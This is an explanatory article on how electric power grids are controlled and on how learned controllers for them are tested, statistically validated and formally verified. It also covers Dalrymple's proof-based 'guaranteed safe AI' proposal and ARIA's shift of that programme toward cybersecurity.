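# Testing and statistical validation of complex control systems: the electric power grid and learned controllers

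## How a power grid is controlled, and what verification and validation mean

An electric power grid is the network of power plants, high-voltage lines, transformers and control equipment that supplies electricity across a region. The wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand from one second to the next. Many automatic controllers and human operators keep the two in balance. Engineers trust these controls mostly because of tests, simulations, measurements and operating records. Mathematical proofs play a smaller part because they can only apply to a model of the grid. Engineers now have to ask what the same kinds of evidence can establish about newer, learned controllers, whose decision rules come from data or from trial and error in a simulator.

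### Frequency and voltage

The grid's alternating current completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and most of the world, and 60 in North America. This rate is the grid's frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), and it comes from the rotation of the generators. Across a large interconnected area, the conventional generators all turn in step, and NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) compares such an area to a single large machine. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid.) The generators slow down when demand exceeds supply and speed up when supply exceeds demand. Frequency therefore continuously indicates the balance between supply and demand, and any plant can measure it at its own terminals without a message from a control centre.

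Manufacturers build equipment for a narrow band of frequencies. Large steam turbines vibrate harmfully at the wrong speed, so their protection disconnects them before the damage builds up. When the frequency is already low, this removes more supply and lowers it further. Motors offset part of the lost supply because they slow down and draw less power. But NERC points out that if nothing else helped, the frequency would keep falling until demand matched the remaining generation, and that frequency could be low enough to cause cascading outages or a frequency collapse.

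Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, differs from one substation to the next, while frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a grid. Excessive voltage breaks down insulation, and protective equipment disconnects plants to prevent this, as happened in the Iberian blackout of 2025. When voltage is too low, motors stall and draw more current, which lowers the voltage further. Operators correct voltage with transformers and with generators and other devices that supply or absorb reactive power, the part of the power flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no net work. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so it has to be supplied or absorbed near the problem.

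### The layers of control

Inertia is the first thing to oppose a change in frequency. The heavy rotors of generators and motors hold kinetic energy, and when supply falls short, this energy flows into the grid at once, without any sensor or decision. The Western Interstate Energy Board (2016), an organisation of western American states and Canadian provinces, therefore describes inertia as a physical characteristic of the connected machines, not a control action. Inertia only slows the change in frequency, which gives the grid's controls time to respond.

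Next, the governor on each participating generator automatically compares the local frequency with the nominal value and admits more steam, water or fuel when the frequency is low. A governor with a "droop" of 5% would take its generator from zero to full output if the frequency fell by 5%, which is 2.5 Hz on a 50 Hz grid, and it responds in proportion to smaller errors. This response, called primary control, starts within the first few seconds. It can't fully restore the nominal frequency, because the extra output lasts only as long as the frequency stays low.

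Removing that error is the work of secondary control, which NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) separates from primary control by where the decision takes place: primary control acts on measurements at the device, secondary control comes from a central control room. In North America each region's balancing authority, the organisation that matches supply to demand there, computes a quantity called area control error. Leaving out small corrections for metering and clock time, it is

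ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency),

where B, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, expresses how much the region owes the grid in support when the frequency is off. NERC gives an example. A region with B = −50 has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310 MW, and the frequency is 60.01 Hz, slightly high. The first term is −10 MW. The second adds 5 MW, because at a high frequency the region is supposed to draw a little extra. The result is −5 MW, and the region should generate 5 MW more. Software recomputes the figure every few seconds and sends raise or lower signals to selected plants, which restore the frequency over about one to ten minutes.

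Dispatch works from ten minutes to hours ahead. Operators and scheduling software determine which plants run and at what output. They also replace the reserves that the faster layers have used up, so the grid is ready for the next loss.

A protection relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one spot and disconnects a line, a plant or a group of customers when the measurement stays past a threshold for longer than a set delay. Engineers call the threshold and delay the protection setting. The relay does nothing in normal operation, but it can act in a fraction of a second, and only inertia acts faster. Under-frequency relays are the last defence against a shortage of generation. They cut off blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Human operators supervise all of these controls, order manual changes over minutes and longer, and rebuild the grid after a blackout.

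### How fast the frequency falls

A worked example shows why the fast layers have to be automatic. The generators running on a 50 Hz grid are producing their full combined rating S of 30 GW when a plant supplying 1 GW suddenly disconnects. The inertia constant H is how long the energy stored in the rotors could supply the machines' full rated output. With H = 4 s, the stored energy is H × S = 120 gigawatt-seconds.

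Kinetic energy grows with the square of the speed, so a small fall in frequency of 1% releases about 2% of it, or 2.4 gigawatt-seconds. That covers a shortage of 1 GW for 2.4 seconds. The frequency must therefore fall by 1%, half a hertz, in about 2.4 seconds. In general form, with f0 for the nominal frequency and ΔP for the lost power:

initial rate of fall = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S) = 50 × 1 / (2 × 4 × 30) ≈ 0.21 Hz per second.

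(Strictly, the lost plant takes its own rotor with it, which makes the fall slightly faster.)

Suppose that relays start to cut off customers at 49 Hz. If nothing responded, the frequency would fall that far in 4.8 seconds. Governors have longer than that to supply the missing gigawatt, because any power they add slows the fall. If their output rises evenly and reaches 1 GW after T seconds, the shortage averages half a gigawatt over that time, and the frequency drops by about 0.104 × T Hz before it stops falling. The governors therefore have 9.6 seconds to reach 1 GW if the frequency is to stay above 49 Hz, and 4.8 seconds if it is to stay above 49.5 Hz. Halving the grid's inertia would halve both times.

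The central layer cannot meet such deadlines. Its telemetry typically collects each measurement every two to six seconds, according to NERC. In the example, the frequency drops by 0.4 to 1.25 Hz between readings, and an operator would barely have had time to notice the alarm.

The governors then hold the frequency at a steady value below 50 Hz. Suppose 10 GW of the remaining plant has spare capacity and a 5% droop, meaning that a 2.5 Hz fall in frequency would raise its output by its full rating. Raising output by the required 1 GW, a tenth of that rating, takes a fall of 0.25 Hz. The frequency therefore settles at 49.75 Hz until secondary control brings it back to 50 Hz.

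The same imbalance changes the frequency of a larger grid much more slowly. *Frequency Measurement Requirements and Usage*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, includes a recording from the moment when a link exporting 1,000 MW from France to Great Britain failed. The failure left continental Europe with a surplus as large as the shortage in the example, but the frequency there rose at only 0.010 to 0.017 Hz per second, about twelve to twenty times more slowly, and settled 0.043 Hz higher. By the formula, those rates imply roughly 1,500 to 2,500 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, compared with 120 in the example.

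So the example describes a small grid, or a piece of a large one. In a study of frequency stability in continental Europe, ENTSO-E did not consider lower inertia critical for its reference loss of 3,000 MW as long as the system stays in one piece. It was more worried about a split like the one on 4 November 2006, when the grid broke into separate parts, each with its own imbalance and only a share of the inertia. EirGrid, which operates the small Irish transmission system, treats a fast change of frequency as a possible cause of instability in itself.

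### Contingencies, inverters and learned controllers

A contingency is the sudden loss of a grid component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Grid operators plan for contingencies using the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid with N components in service to stay within its limits after losing any one of them. Whether the grid meets this criterion depends on its operating state, meaning the demand, generation, voltages, flows and connected equipment at that moment. Losing the same line may be harmless on a mild night but dangerous on a hot afternoon. The criterion also doesn't cover two unrelated losses at once, and there are far too many combinations to test one by one.

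The spread of inverter-based resources has made both the planning and the physics harder. FERC (2025), the US federal energy regulator, approved a definition of such a resource as a plant made up of individual devices that export power through power electronics, such as an inverter, and that run together as one resource at a common connection point. Solar farms, batteries, fuel cells and most modern wind farms qualify. An inverter has no heavy rotor coupled to the grid. It can imitate inertia and governor action through sensing and software, with what NERC calls varying degrees of success, so the plant's response to a disturbance depends largely on how it was programmed. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) recounts that some plants respond to a dip in voltage or frequency by reducing their output, pausing it or disconnecting,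 which is the opposite of what the grid needs. The desired behaviour, which engineers call ride-through, is to stay connected and perform as required through a short disturbance.

An inverter's program is still usually a rule that an engineer wrote. A learned controller gets its rule from fitting to data, or from trial and error in a simulation. The rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Anyone who knows a governor's droop and limits can work out its response to a frequency it has never encountered. Nobody can do the same by reading the numbers in a neural network, and good behaviour in two tested situations does not guarantee good behaviour in a situation between them. Xie's review of the field, *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, attributes the difficulty to decision boundaries that come from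 the training data rather than from physical laws, so the controller may act unpredictably in conditions absent from the data. How often this happens has to be measured for each controller.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system or model meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements, or the model, fit the real system and its use. A system can pass verification and still fail validation if its specification is wrong. On a grid, both terms apply to three different objects, and much confusion arises when writers don't say which one they mean.

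| Object | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| A component, such as a relay | Does it trip at its set voltage and delay? | Is that setting right for this place on the grid as it now is? |
| A model of a plant or of the grid | Do its structure and numbers match the design and settings on file? | Does it reproduce what instruments recorded? |
| The grid as a whole | Does it meet the N-1 criterion in the present operating state? | Do N-1 and the other rules cover the events that really happen to it? |

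American grid rules now distinguish between verifying a model and validating it. FERC's 2026 order approved NERC's definitions, under which model verification means reviewing design and settings documents, and model validation means comparing simulation results with measurements. An earlier draft, NERC's *Verification of Dynamic Models and Data for BES Connected Facilities* (2022), had called verification a static process and validation a dynamic one. MOD-026-2, the standard that relies on these definitions, has been mandatory since 1 April 2026, according to the equipment maker GE Vernova.

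Neither check can replace the other. Texas RE's *Verification of Models and Data with an IBR Focus*, from the body that oversees reliability standards in Texas, reports frequent mismatches between the settings plant owners had on record and those in the equipment, including important ones such as droop and voltage ride-through. Many owners needed help from a consultant or the manufacturer to look up their own settings. A model that copies incorrect recorded settings passes a document review but still misrepresents the plant. Conversely, a model with two wrong numbers that happen to cancel out may reproduce one recorded disturbance very well and fail on the next.

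The bottom row of the table depends on the middle one. To check whether the grid meets the N-1 criterion, a computer removes each line in turn from a model and calculates the result; nobody disconnects all the real lines. An error in the model therefore carries over into the conclusion about the grid. *Model Validation Using Phasor Measurement Unit Data* (Silverstein, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) lists the August 1996 blackout of western North America among the outages that inaccurate models contributed to. The planning models of the time could not predict the instability that caused the blackout.

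### Why nobody can test the whole grid like a product

Each power grid is one of a kind, so engineers cannot destroy a dozen copies in tests, change the design and test a dozen more, as a car maker can with a new model. North America has four large interconnections, the Eastern, the Western, Texas and Quebec, and they differ so much in size and equipment that engineers would learn little about one by testing another.

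The grid is also always in service, so testing it to failure would cause a blackout. A similar problem arises with single plants. Several grid operators asked FERC to require detailed electrical models even of older inverter plants whose manufacturers no longer support such models. NERC replied that the owners would have to stress their plants deliberately to learn how they respond to large disturbances, which would put reliability at risk. FERC agreed with NERC and kept the exemption for these plants, partly for that reason and partly because of the cost. The decision left unresolved the operators' concern that planners cannot accurately assess a system with many inverters without such models.

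A test result describes the grid only as it was on the day of the test, because demand and generation shift by the minute, crews take lines out for maintenance and put them back, and a software update can alter a plant's behaviour overnight. Model updates can lag behind these changes. NERC's *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* (2025), a late draft of MOD-026-2, gives owners 180 days to submit a new model after a change in hardware, software or settings that affects a plant's response. Planners must compare their model of the wider system with its actual behaviour at least once every 24 months.

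No single organisation owns the grid. In estimating the burden of its order, FERC counted about 1,834 generator owners, 341 transmission owners, 97 balancing authorities and 12 reliability coordinators, which oversee wide areas. Each owner changes its own part, and the combination exists only in operation, so nobody can freeze the whole design and test it beforehand, as a manufacturer can with a product before sale.

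Engineers instead rely on several kinds of partial evidence. Mathematical proofs can show that a controller keeps a model of the grid within its limits in every situation the model allows. A run of tests without failure puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate, if the tests resemble actual use. Engineers can simulate thousands of equipment losses that would be too dangerous to cause on a real grid. Tests in the laboratory and, in careful steps, on the live grid include the real hardware and software, which a model may misrepresent. Generators fail somewhere on a large grid every day, and engineers can check their models against recordings of these disturbances. Decades of outage and blackout records show the frequency and size of failures of the system as a whole. Learned controllers have been tried on simulated grids and, in a small number of trials, on real ones. Anyone approving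 such a controller has to combine these trials with safeguards and a gradual start.

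## Mathematical proofs about grid controllers, and the dispute over relying on them

A proof covers every disturbance that its model allows, including those nobody thought to try, whereas a test or simulation follows one disturbance at a time. This makes proofs attractive for learned controllers, whose untested behaviour is hard to predict. Researchers have proved that certain learned controllers return a modelled grid to equilibrium after a disturbance. For other neural networks, they have computed the worst output that any input in a given range can produce.

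### A stability proof for learned frequency control

A governor with droop responds in proportion to the frequency error, but an inverter can follow almost any response curve. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020) searched for a better curve using reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error in a simulator. They also wanted to be certain that the learned curve would not destabilise the grid.

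Their model of the grid is the swing equation, which is Newton's law of motion for rotating machines. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. At each bus,

M × dω/dt = P − Pe − D × ω − u(ω).

Here ω is the deviation of the local frequency from its nominal value, and M measures the inertia at the bus. P is local generation minus local demand, and Pe is the power that flows out along the lines. The term D × ω combines the response of conventional generators and of motors that slow down. The learned controller is u(ω), the amount by which the inverter cuts its output when the frequency is high. When the frequency is low, u is negative and the inverter adds power. The flow between two buses depends on the angle between them, which is how far the alternating voltage at one runs ahead of that at the other.

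The proof uses a method developed by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The goal is to find a quantity V that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere around it, and always falling while the system moves. A system with such a quantity must come to rest. For a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, V is the ball's energy.

Energy works for the grid too. Suppose for now that total generation equals total demand, so that the frequency will settle at exactly its nominal value. Take

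V = ½ Σ M × ω² + W,

where Σ adds up all the buses. The first part is the kinetic energy of the swings. The second, W, is a potential energy that depends on the angles. The lines behave like springs that pull two buses back together when their angles drift apart, and W is the energy in the springs. When the angle at a bus advances, W rises by Pe − P for each unit of angle.

Now follow V through time. Each angle advances at the rate ω, so W changes at the rate Σ ω × (Pe − P). The kinetic part changes at the rate Σ ω × M × dω/dt, and the swing equation gives M × dω/dt. Adding the two,

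dV/dt = Σ ω × (P − Pe − D × ω − u(ω)) + Σ ω × (Pe − P) = −Σ D × ω² − Σ ω × u(ω).

The power flows cancel because energy that leaves the rotors goes into the springs and comes back, so only the friction remains. The term with D can never be positive. Neither can the term with u if u always has the same sign as ω, meaning the inverter cuts its output when the frequency is high and adds power when it is low. V then cannot rise, whatever the shape of the curve and for any positive values of M and D.

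The proof still has a gap, because dV/dt is also zero at any instant when every ω is zero but the angles are out of place. Cui and colleagues close this gap by adding a small correction to V. They then show that dV/dt ≤ −c × V for some positive number c, so V shrinks at least exponentially.

A grid that has just lost a power plant doesn't settle at its nominal frequency, however. Primary control holds it slightly lower, as in the earlier example that ended at 49.75 Hz. For this case the proof measures the kinetic energy relative to the new resting value, ω*, and the controller's term becomes

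−Σ (ω − ω*) × (u(ω) − u(ω*)).

This is never positive if u never decreases as ω increases. Having the right sign is no longer enough, as an invented example shows. A grid has lost 1 GW, and D supplies 0.5 GW for each hertz of dip. A learned controller adds power in proportion to the dip, up to 1.2 GW at 0.4 Hz, then backs off steadily to 0.2 GW at 0.8 Hz and stays there. Its response always has the right sign, but the total response equals the missing 1 GW at three different dips, 0.29 Hz, 0.6 Hz and 1.6 Hz. The frequency normally stops falling at the first. If a second, brief loss pushes the dip past 0.6 Hz, the total response falls short of 1 GW, and the frequency keeps falling until it reaches 48.4 Hz, below the 49 Hz at which relays in the earlier example start to cut off customers. With a controller that never backs off, the total response can equal 1 GW at only one frequency.

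### Building the condition into the network

Training alone would not guarantee such a curve, so Cui and colleagues built the condition into the network. Its units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative inputs into zero. For frequencies above nominal, the units switch on one after another as ω grows, and each changes the slope of the curve. If units with weights of 4, −3 and 6 switch on at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 Hz, the slope is 4, then 4 − 3 = 1, then 4 − 3 + 6 = 7. The curve never falls as long as none of these running totals is negative. The researchers express the weights in a form that keeps the totals at zero or above, whatever adjustments training makes. A mirrored set of units handles low frequencies, and a final step caps the output at what the inverter can deliver.

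Cui and colleagues tested the constrained controller on a simulated 39-bus grid with ten generators, modelled on New England. For comparison, they trained an ordinary neural network on the same task without the condition. Each training run used 600 rounds of 800 random starting states, or 480,000 two-second simulations, and the training cost settled to a steady value in both runs. When the researchers then ran the two controllers, the ordinary network set off large, unstable oscillations and the constrained one did not. The training cost had shown no sign of this problem, which they attributed to the finite number of trajectories that training can check.

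The condition did not worsen performance in these trials. Over a range of starting frequencies, the constrained controller's combined penalty for frequency deviation and control effort was about 11% lower than that of the best straight-line droop. After a sudden rise in demand, it kept the largest frequency deviation similar to droop's with much less effort from the inverters.

### Which assumptions hold on a real grid

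The theorem assumes only a few properties of the controller and does not require exact values for inertia or line strength. This is an advantage because those values are often wrong in grid models. The theorem does depend on the form of the equations.

| Assumption | On a real grid |
|---|---|
| Lines lose no power | Close to true for high-voltage lines, less so for the local networks that connect many solar plants and batteries |
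| Voltages stay constant | False in some of the worst events, such as the Iberian blackout of 2025 |
| The inverter measures frequency and responds at once | False: both steps take time |
| Conventional generators respond at once, in proportion to ω | False: governors and turbines need seconds |
| The equipment in service stays the same during the swing | False whenever a protection relay disconnects something |
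| Connected buses stay less than 90 degrees apart | Usual in normal operation, false when a grid starts to split |

Delay matters most for a steep curve, and the theorem allows a curve of any steepness. In the earlier example of a 50 Hz grid with 120 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, M is 4.8 GW-seconds per hertz. A 1 GW fleet of batteries that reaches full power at a deviation of 0.025 Hz has a slope of k = 40 GW per hertz. If nothing else responds to the deviation, and the controller acts after a delay of τ seconds, the grid is stable only if k × τ / M is less than π/2. The largest tolerable delay is then 1.57 × 4.8 / 40, or about 0.19 seconds. With a longer delay, the batteries adjust their power at the wrong moment and the frequency swings without settling, even though the controller meets the theorem's condition.

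The published theorem also covers every starting state in which connected buses are less than 90 degrees apart, at any frequency. This seems too broad, because a generator that spins much faster than its neighbours can swing past 90 degrees while V falls the whole time, just as a ball at the bottom of a bowl can escape if it moves fast enough. The argument is sound for states with too little energy to reach 90 degrees. Even for those states, it shows only that the grid eventually settles, and the frequency could dip below 49 Hz before it does.

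Cui and colleagues knew that their equations were a simplification, and their simulations used a more detailed generator model with turbines, governors and the circuits that inverters use to measure frequency. The controller stayed stable in those simulations, which is useful evidence, but the theorem does not extend to the detailed model.

Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, designed a learned controller for wind turbines in a microgrid, a small local grid that here runs on diesel and wind. An optimiser first computes good responses to many sample disturbances. A neural network then learns to imitate them, under the constraint that a Lyapunov function must fall at every time step. The proof includes the lags of the diesel engine and its governor, which the swing equation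 above leaves out. To make the proof possible, the researchers reduce the whole microgrid to four quantities and linear equations.

This proof, too, shows only that the system returns to rest. The controller learns the frequency limits by imitating the optimiser's examples, so it may not respect them exactly. Kamal and colleagues therefore checked it in a detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid. Their list of contributions describes the frequency deviations as "close to" the safety limits, which is a weaker claim than saying they stay within them.

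### Finding the worst output of a trained network

Most neural networks don't have a structure that allows a general theorem, but their worst behaviour can still be calculated, at least for networks of moderate size. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, introduced this kind of calculation to power systems, using networks that label an operating state as safe or unsafe.

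The method depends on the fact that a ReLU has only two modes. Call its input s and its output z, and suppose that s always lies between −3 and 5. Introduce a switch r that can only be 0 or 1, and require

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ 5 × r, and z ≤ s + 3 × (1 − r).

If r = 0, the first and third conditions force z to be 0, and the second then requires s to be zero or negative. If r = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal s. So these four linear conditions reproduce the ReLU exactly. Encoding every unit this way turns the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. A standard solver can then search for the input that gives the worst output.

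A network with one ReLU might set a generator's output to 0.75 × x + max(x − 92, 0) MW, where x is a demand between 60 and 100 MW and the generator's limit is 80 MW. When x is at most 92, the ReLU is off and the output is at most 69 MW. When x is above 92, the ReLU is on and the output is 1.75 × x − 92, which reaches 83 MW at x = 100. The worst violation is therefore exactly 3 MW. Tests at demands of 60, 70, 80 and 90 MW would find no violation.

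A network with three layers of 50 units has 150 switches and 2¹⁵⁰ possible combinations, about 10⁴⁵. The solver avoids trying them all by calculating limits for whole groups of combinations and discarding every group that cannot contain the worst case. Its answer is exact if it finishes, but it may not finish. For a simulated 162-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used a network with 400 units, and the solver had no answer after 50 minutes. They then trained a version with 80% of the connections set to zero. The solver finished in 22 seconds on this version, and the network was 99.7% accurate on test data.

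The proofs concern the network's labels, which may be wrong. On a 9-bus grid, the researchers calculated how far generation and demand could rise from their minimum before the network labelled some state unsafe. For the sparse network the answer was 32.7% of the range, but heavy sampling of the grid model put the true figure at about 31.7%. The solver had proved that the network would label as safe a region slightly larger than the truly safe one. The calculation verified the network's behaviour, and only a comparison with the grid model exposed the mistake.

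High accuracy can also hide such errors. On a 14-bus grid, a network labelled 99.8% of test states correctly, but labelling every state unsafe would have scored 99.0%, because so few were safe. In a harder 162-bus case with uncertain wind and demand, a network labelled 609 of 13,944 unsafe states "safe".

### How much testing on samples had missed

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) studied neural networks that make decisions rather than assign labels. Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without overloading a generator or a line. A neural network can approximate the solution much faster than an ordinary solver, but its answer may break those limits. The researchers used a simplified version with linear equations and fixed voltages. They trained networks for seven test grids with between 9 and 300 buses,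 varying each customer group's demand independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

The networks did well by ordinary standards, with an average error below 1% of a generator's range. The researchers then compared the worst violation among all 100,000 training and test samples with the true worst case found by the solver.

| Test grid | Worst generator violation in the samples | True worst case |
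|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW |
| 39 buses | 51.9 MW | 270.6 MW |
| 118 buses | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW |
| 300 buses | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW |

Across all the grids, with line overloads included, the true worst case averaged 6.7 times the worst sample. The largest ratio was 32.7, for a line overload on the 118-bus grid. That violation was 998 MW, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum demand. On the 57-bus grid, the solver proved that no demand in the range could make the network overload a line.

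The worst cases lay at the edges of the range of demands, which helps to explain why the samples missed them. If a violation occurred only when twenty demands were all in the top tenth of their ranges, a random sample would have a 0.1²⁰ chance of meeting that condition, and 100,000 samples would almost certainly miss it. Such high demands may coincide far more often on a real grid than in independent random samples, because a heatwave raises demand everywhere at once.

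Based on this finding, Venzke and colleagues kept the networks trained on demands from 60% to 100% but used them only between 68% and 92%. On the three grids they tried, this cut every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) reports that training with a penalty for breaking generator limits also reduced the worst generator violation by at least 25%.

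Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, extended the approach to the full equations, with varying voltages and reactive power, and to grids of 57 to 793 buses. At each training step, they pass the whole range of inputs through the network and calculate limits on its outputs, which is faster than running the exact solver used previously. The limits can be wider than the true range because the calculation doesn't keep track of which units rise and fall together. Training then reduces a loss that includes the resulting estimate of the worst violation.

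Whether the network could be verified depended on its design. One design predicts generator settings and leaves a conventional program to calculate the voltages and flows. Giraud and colleagues could not trace limits through that program because it finds its answer by repeated trial. Their other design predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple algebra then gives all the flows. The predicted voltages may not match the actual demand exactly, and the researchers accept a total mismatch of up to 1%.

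They report the first complete verification of all operating limits for large networks of this kind, meaning that they calculated a guaranteed ceiling for each violation. Where the ceiling is zero, the limit is safe. Elsewhere, the limit may be violated, but by no more than the ceiling. The step from 300 buses to 793 with more realistic equations is considerable, though planning models of a whole interconnection contain tens of thousands of buses.

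All these calculations also assume that the same lines stay in service. If one fails, power takes other routes and the result no longer applies. The 300-bus grid has 411 lines, so covering the loss of each one would take 411 more calculations. Venzke and colleagues needed roughly five minutes per calculation on average, so the full set would take well over a day on their laptop, although several computers could share the work.

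### Dalrymple's case against relying on tests

Some researchers want proofs to become the main evidence for AI in critical infrastructure. Dalrymple (2025) argued for this in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, using the power grid as his main example. He was then directing Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. He believes that AI could detect faults earlier and make better use of batteries and renewable energy, but that current methods of testing AI are inadequate for this purpose.

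His first argument is that tests reach only a tiny fraction of the situations that can arise. A controller might pass tests for equipment failures in many kinds of weather and still fail when a transformer overheats in a heatwave just as clouds cut the output of solar farms. The results of Venzke and colleagues support him, since 100,000 samples missed most of the worst case even on a small, simplified grid.

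Dalrymple also objects that engineers tend to repair failures with ad hoc patches, which may cause new failures. If a controller wrongly shuts down a plant when demand is high, engineers might forbid shutdowns above a certain demand, and the new rule could then block a necessary emergency shutdown. This is a fair warning, but repairs can be more systematic. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used their solver to find 1,152 states near the training examples that their 9-bus network labelled wrongly, and retrained it with these included. Its accuracy on separate test data rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test states that the network could mislabel if their inputs changed by up to 10% fell from 2.9% to 0.9%. They had to repeat the checks after retraining, and a proof must likewise be redone whenever the controller changes.

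The third objection, that tests cannot provide quantitative guarantees about behaviour, goes too far. Failure-free tests put an upper limit on the failure rate, which is a different kind of quantitative guarantee, about how often failures occur. Dalrymple himself cites nuclear power as a model, where systems often have to show a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 a year. Such a figure comes from estimating probabilities, not from proving that failure is impossible.

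### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple's alternative belongs to a family of proposals known as "guaranteed safe AI", each of which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings behave. A specification defines what counts as safe, such as a minimum voltage or a minimum amount of backup power. A verifier checks a proof that the AI's actions will meet the specification in every situation the world model allows.

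In Dalrymple's version, experts write the model and the specification with help from AI. A powerful AI system then produces a narrow controller for one grid and the proof, and a separate program checks the proof before anyone may use the controller. Checking a proof is routine even when finding it is very hard, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Existing work on grids fits this pattern on a small scale.

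| Work | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Swing equations with fixed voltages and no losses | The grid returns to rest | A theorem for all non-decreasing curves |
| Kamal and colleagues | Four linear equations for a microgrid | The microgrid returns to rest | Conditions that training has to satisfy |
| Venzke and colleagues | Simplified power flow on a fixed network | No violation above a calculated size | An exact solver |
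| Giraud and colleagues | Full power flow on a fixed network | The same, with voltage limits | Calculated limits on every output |

None of these world models includes a protection relay, although relays that disconnect plants or lines play a part in most large blackouts. A proof based on these models can therefore be correct and still not account for relays.

Dalrymple's scheme allows for this kind of gap. Once the controller is in service, its operators continuously monitor whether the real grid still matches the model's assumptions, because the guarantee holds only while it does. Some assumptions are easy to monitor, such as which lines are in service or whether voltages are within their normal range. Others may turn out to be false only during a disturbance. If a solar farm's settings differ from those on record, its measurements may look normal until the voltage dips and the plant disconnects.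 The operators may then have seconds to switch to another method of control, and they need evidence that this method is safe too. The scheme therefore depends on measurements and tests when the proof stops applying.

### Objections to proofs, and the replies

Critics of proof-based safety argue that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, where safety matters, and that no complete set of rules exists for most of that world. The grid is one of the more favourable cases because the laws of circuits and rotating machines are very well established. However, engineers often lack correct information about the equipment, and no knowledge of physics would reveal the mismatched settings that Texas RE found.

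Another objection is that real systems are too complex to model in the detail a proof requires, and that nobody can measure their starting state precisely enough. Both problems exist on the grid. Proofs about how the grid behaves over time use drastically simplified equations, and the more realistic calculations for 793 buses cover only one decision at a time. Control centres receive many of their measurements only every few seconds. But a proof can cover a whole region of starting states, as the theorem of Cui and colleagues does, so small measurement errors do not matter.

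Proofs also go out of date, so someone has to keep inspecting the physical system to confirm that it still matches the model. Advocates expect AI to lighten this burden by writing models and proofs quickly and cheaply. Critics doubt that this will happen soon enough. Even if it does, a person or an instrument will still have to compare the recorded settings with the equipment.

The hardest part of a proof may be specifying what to prove. Proving that a battery controller never orders more than its rated power is straightforward, since the property concerns the controller's own output. To prove that the controller never contributes to a blackout, engineers would need a list of every way a blackout can start, including some that no engineer has yet seen.

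Advocates reply that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. Grid research supports this. Cui and colleagues chose a network structure for which stability follows from a short argument, rather than trying to prove a finished network stable, and it performed better than the unrestricted network. The sparse networks of Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis and the voltage-predicting design of Giraud and colleagues are further examples. The reply works well for the controller but less well for the surrounding grid, which no one can redesign for the sake of a proof.

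Advocates can also fairly answer that the critics attack a stronger claim than theirs. Dalrymple promises safety only where the controller's surroundings are consistent with the mathematical model, and he adds monitoring because they may not be. But he invites the criticism elsewhere in his essay when he asks for guarantees that systems behave as intended under all conditions, "including edge cases we haven't explicitly anticipated".

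A proof can cover a case that nobody anticipated if the case is an unusual combination of things the model contains, such as high demand at twenty places at once. Proofs handle these combinations very well, and far better than random samples do. They don't cover cases that depend on something the model leaves out. Dalrymple wrote his essay while the Iberian blackout was still being investigated, and he repeated the view of Spanish grid experts that fluctuating renewable output and synchronisation problems were the likely cause. An engineer who had acted on that view might have chosen a proof about frequency, like the one by Cui and colleagues, which assumes constant voltages. That proof would have offered no protection against the excessive voltage that disconnected plants that day.

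### ARIA's turn to cybersecurity

ARIA had planned to apply such ideas to physical infrastructure. One part of its programme funded applications in "cyber-physical" systems, where software controls physical equipment, but the agency later decided not to go ahead with the second phase of that funding. According to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, the applications work now focuses on cybersecurity, and a revised plan from May 2026 reflects the change. The other main part of the programme is a free set of software tools that AI agents can use to write models and proofs.

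ARIA cites the pace of AI as its reason and does not mention any difficulty with power grids. The agency had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI, through narrow applications with guarantees. This plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available in the meantime. AI then advanced faster than ARIA had projected, and the agency considers the assumption disproved. It chose cybersecurity because it considers the need for guaranteed tools most urgent there. Software may also suit proofs better, since programs often interact with other programs, whose code engineers can inspect exactly, but ARIA does not give this as a reason.

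First-phase projects continue to their planned end, and ARIA is considering extensions for a few that have made exceptional progress. Energy grid balancing remains on ARIA's list of possible demonstrations.

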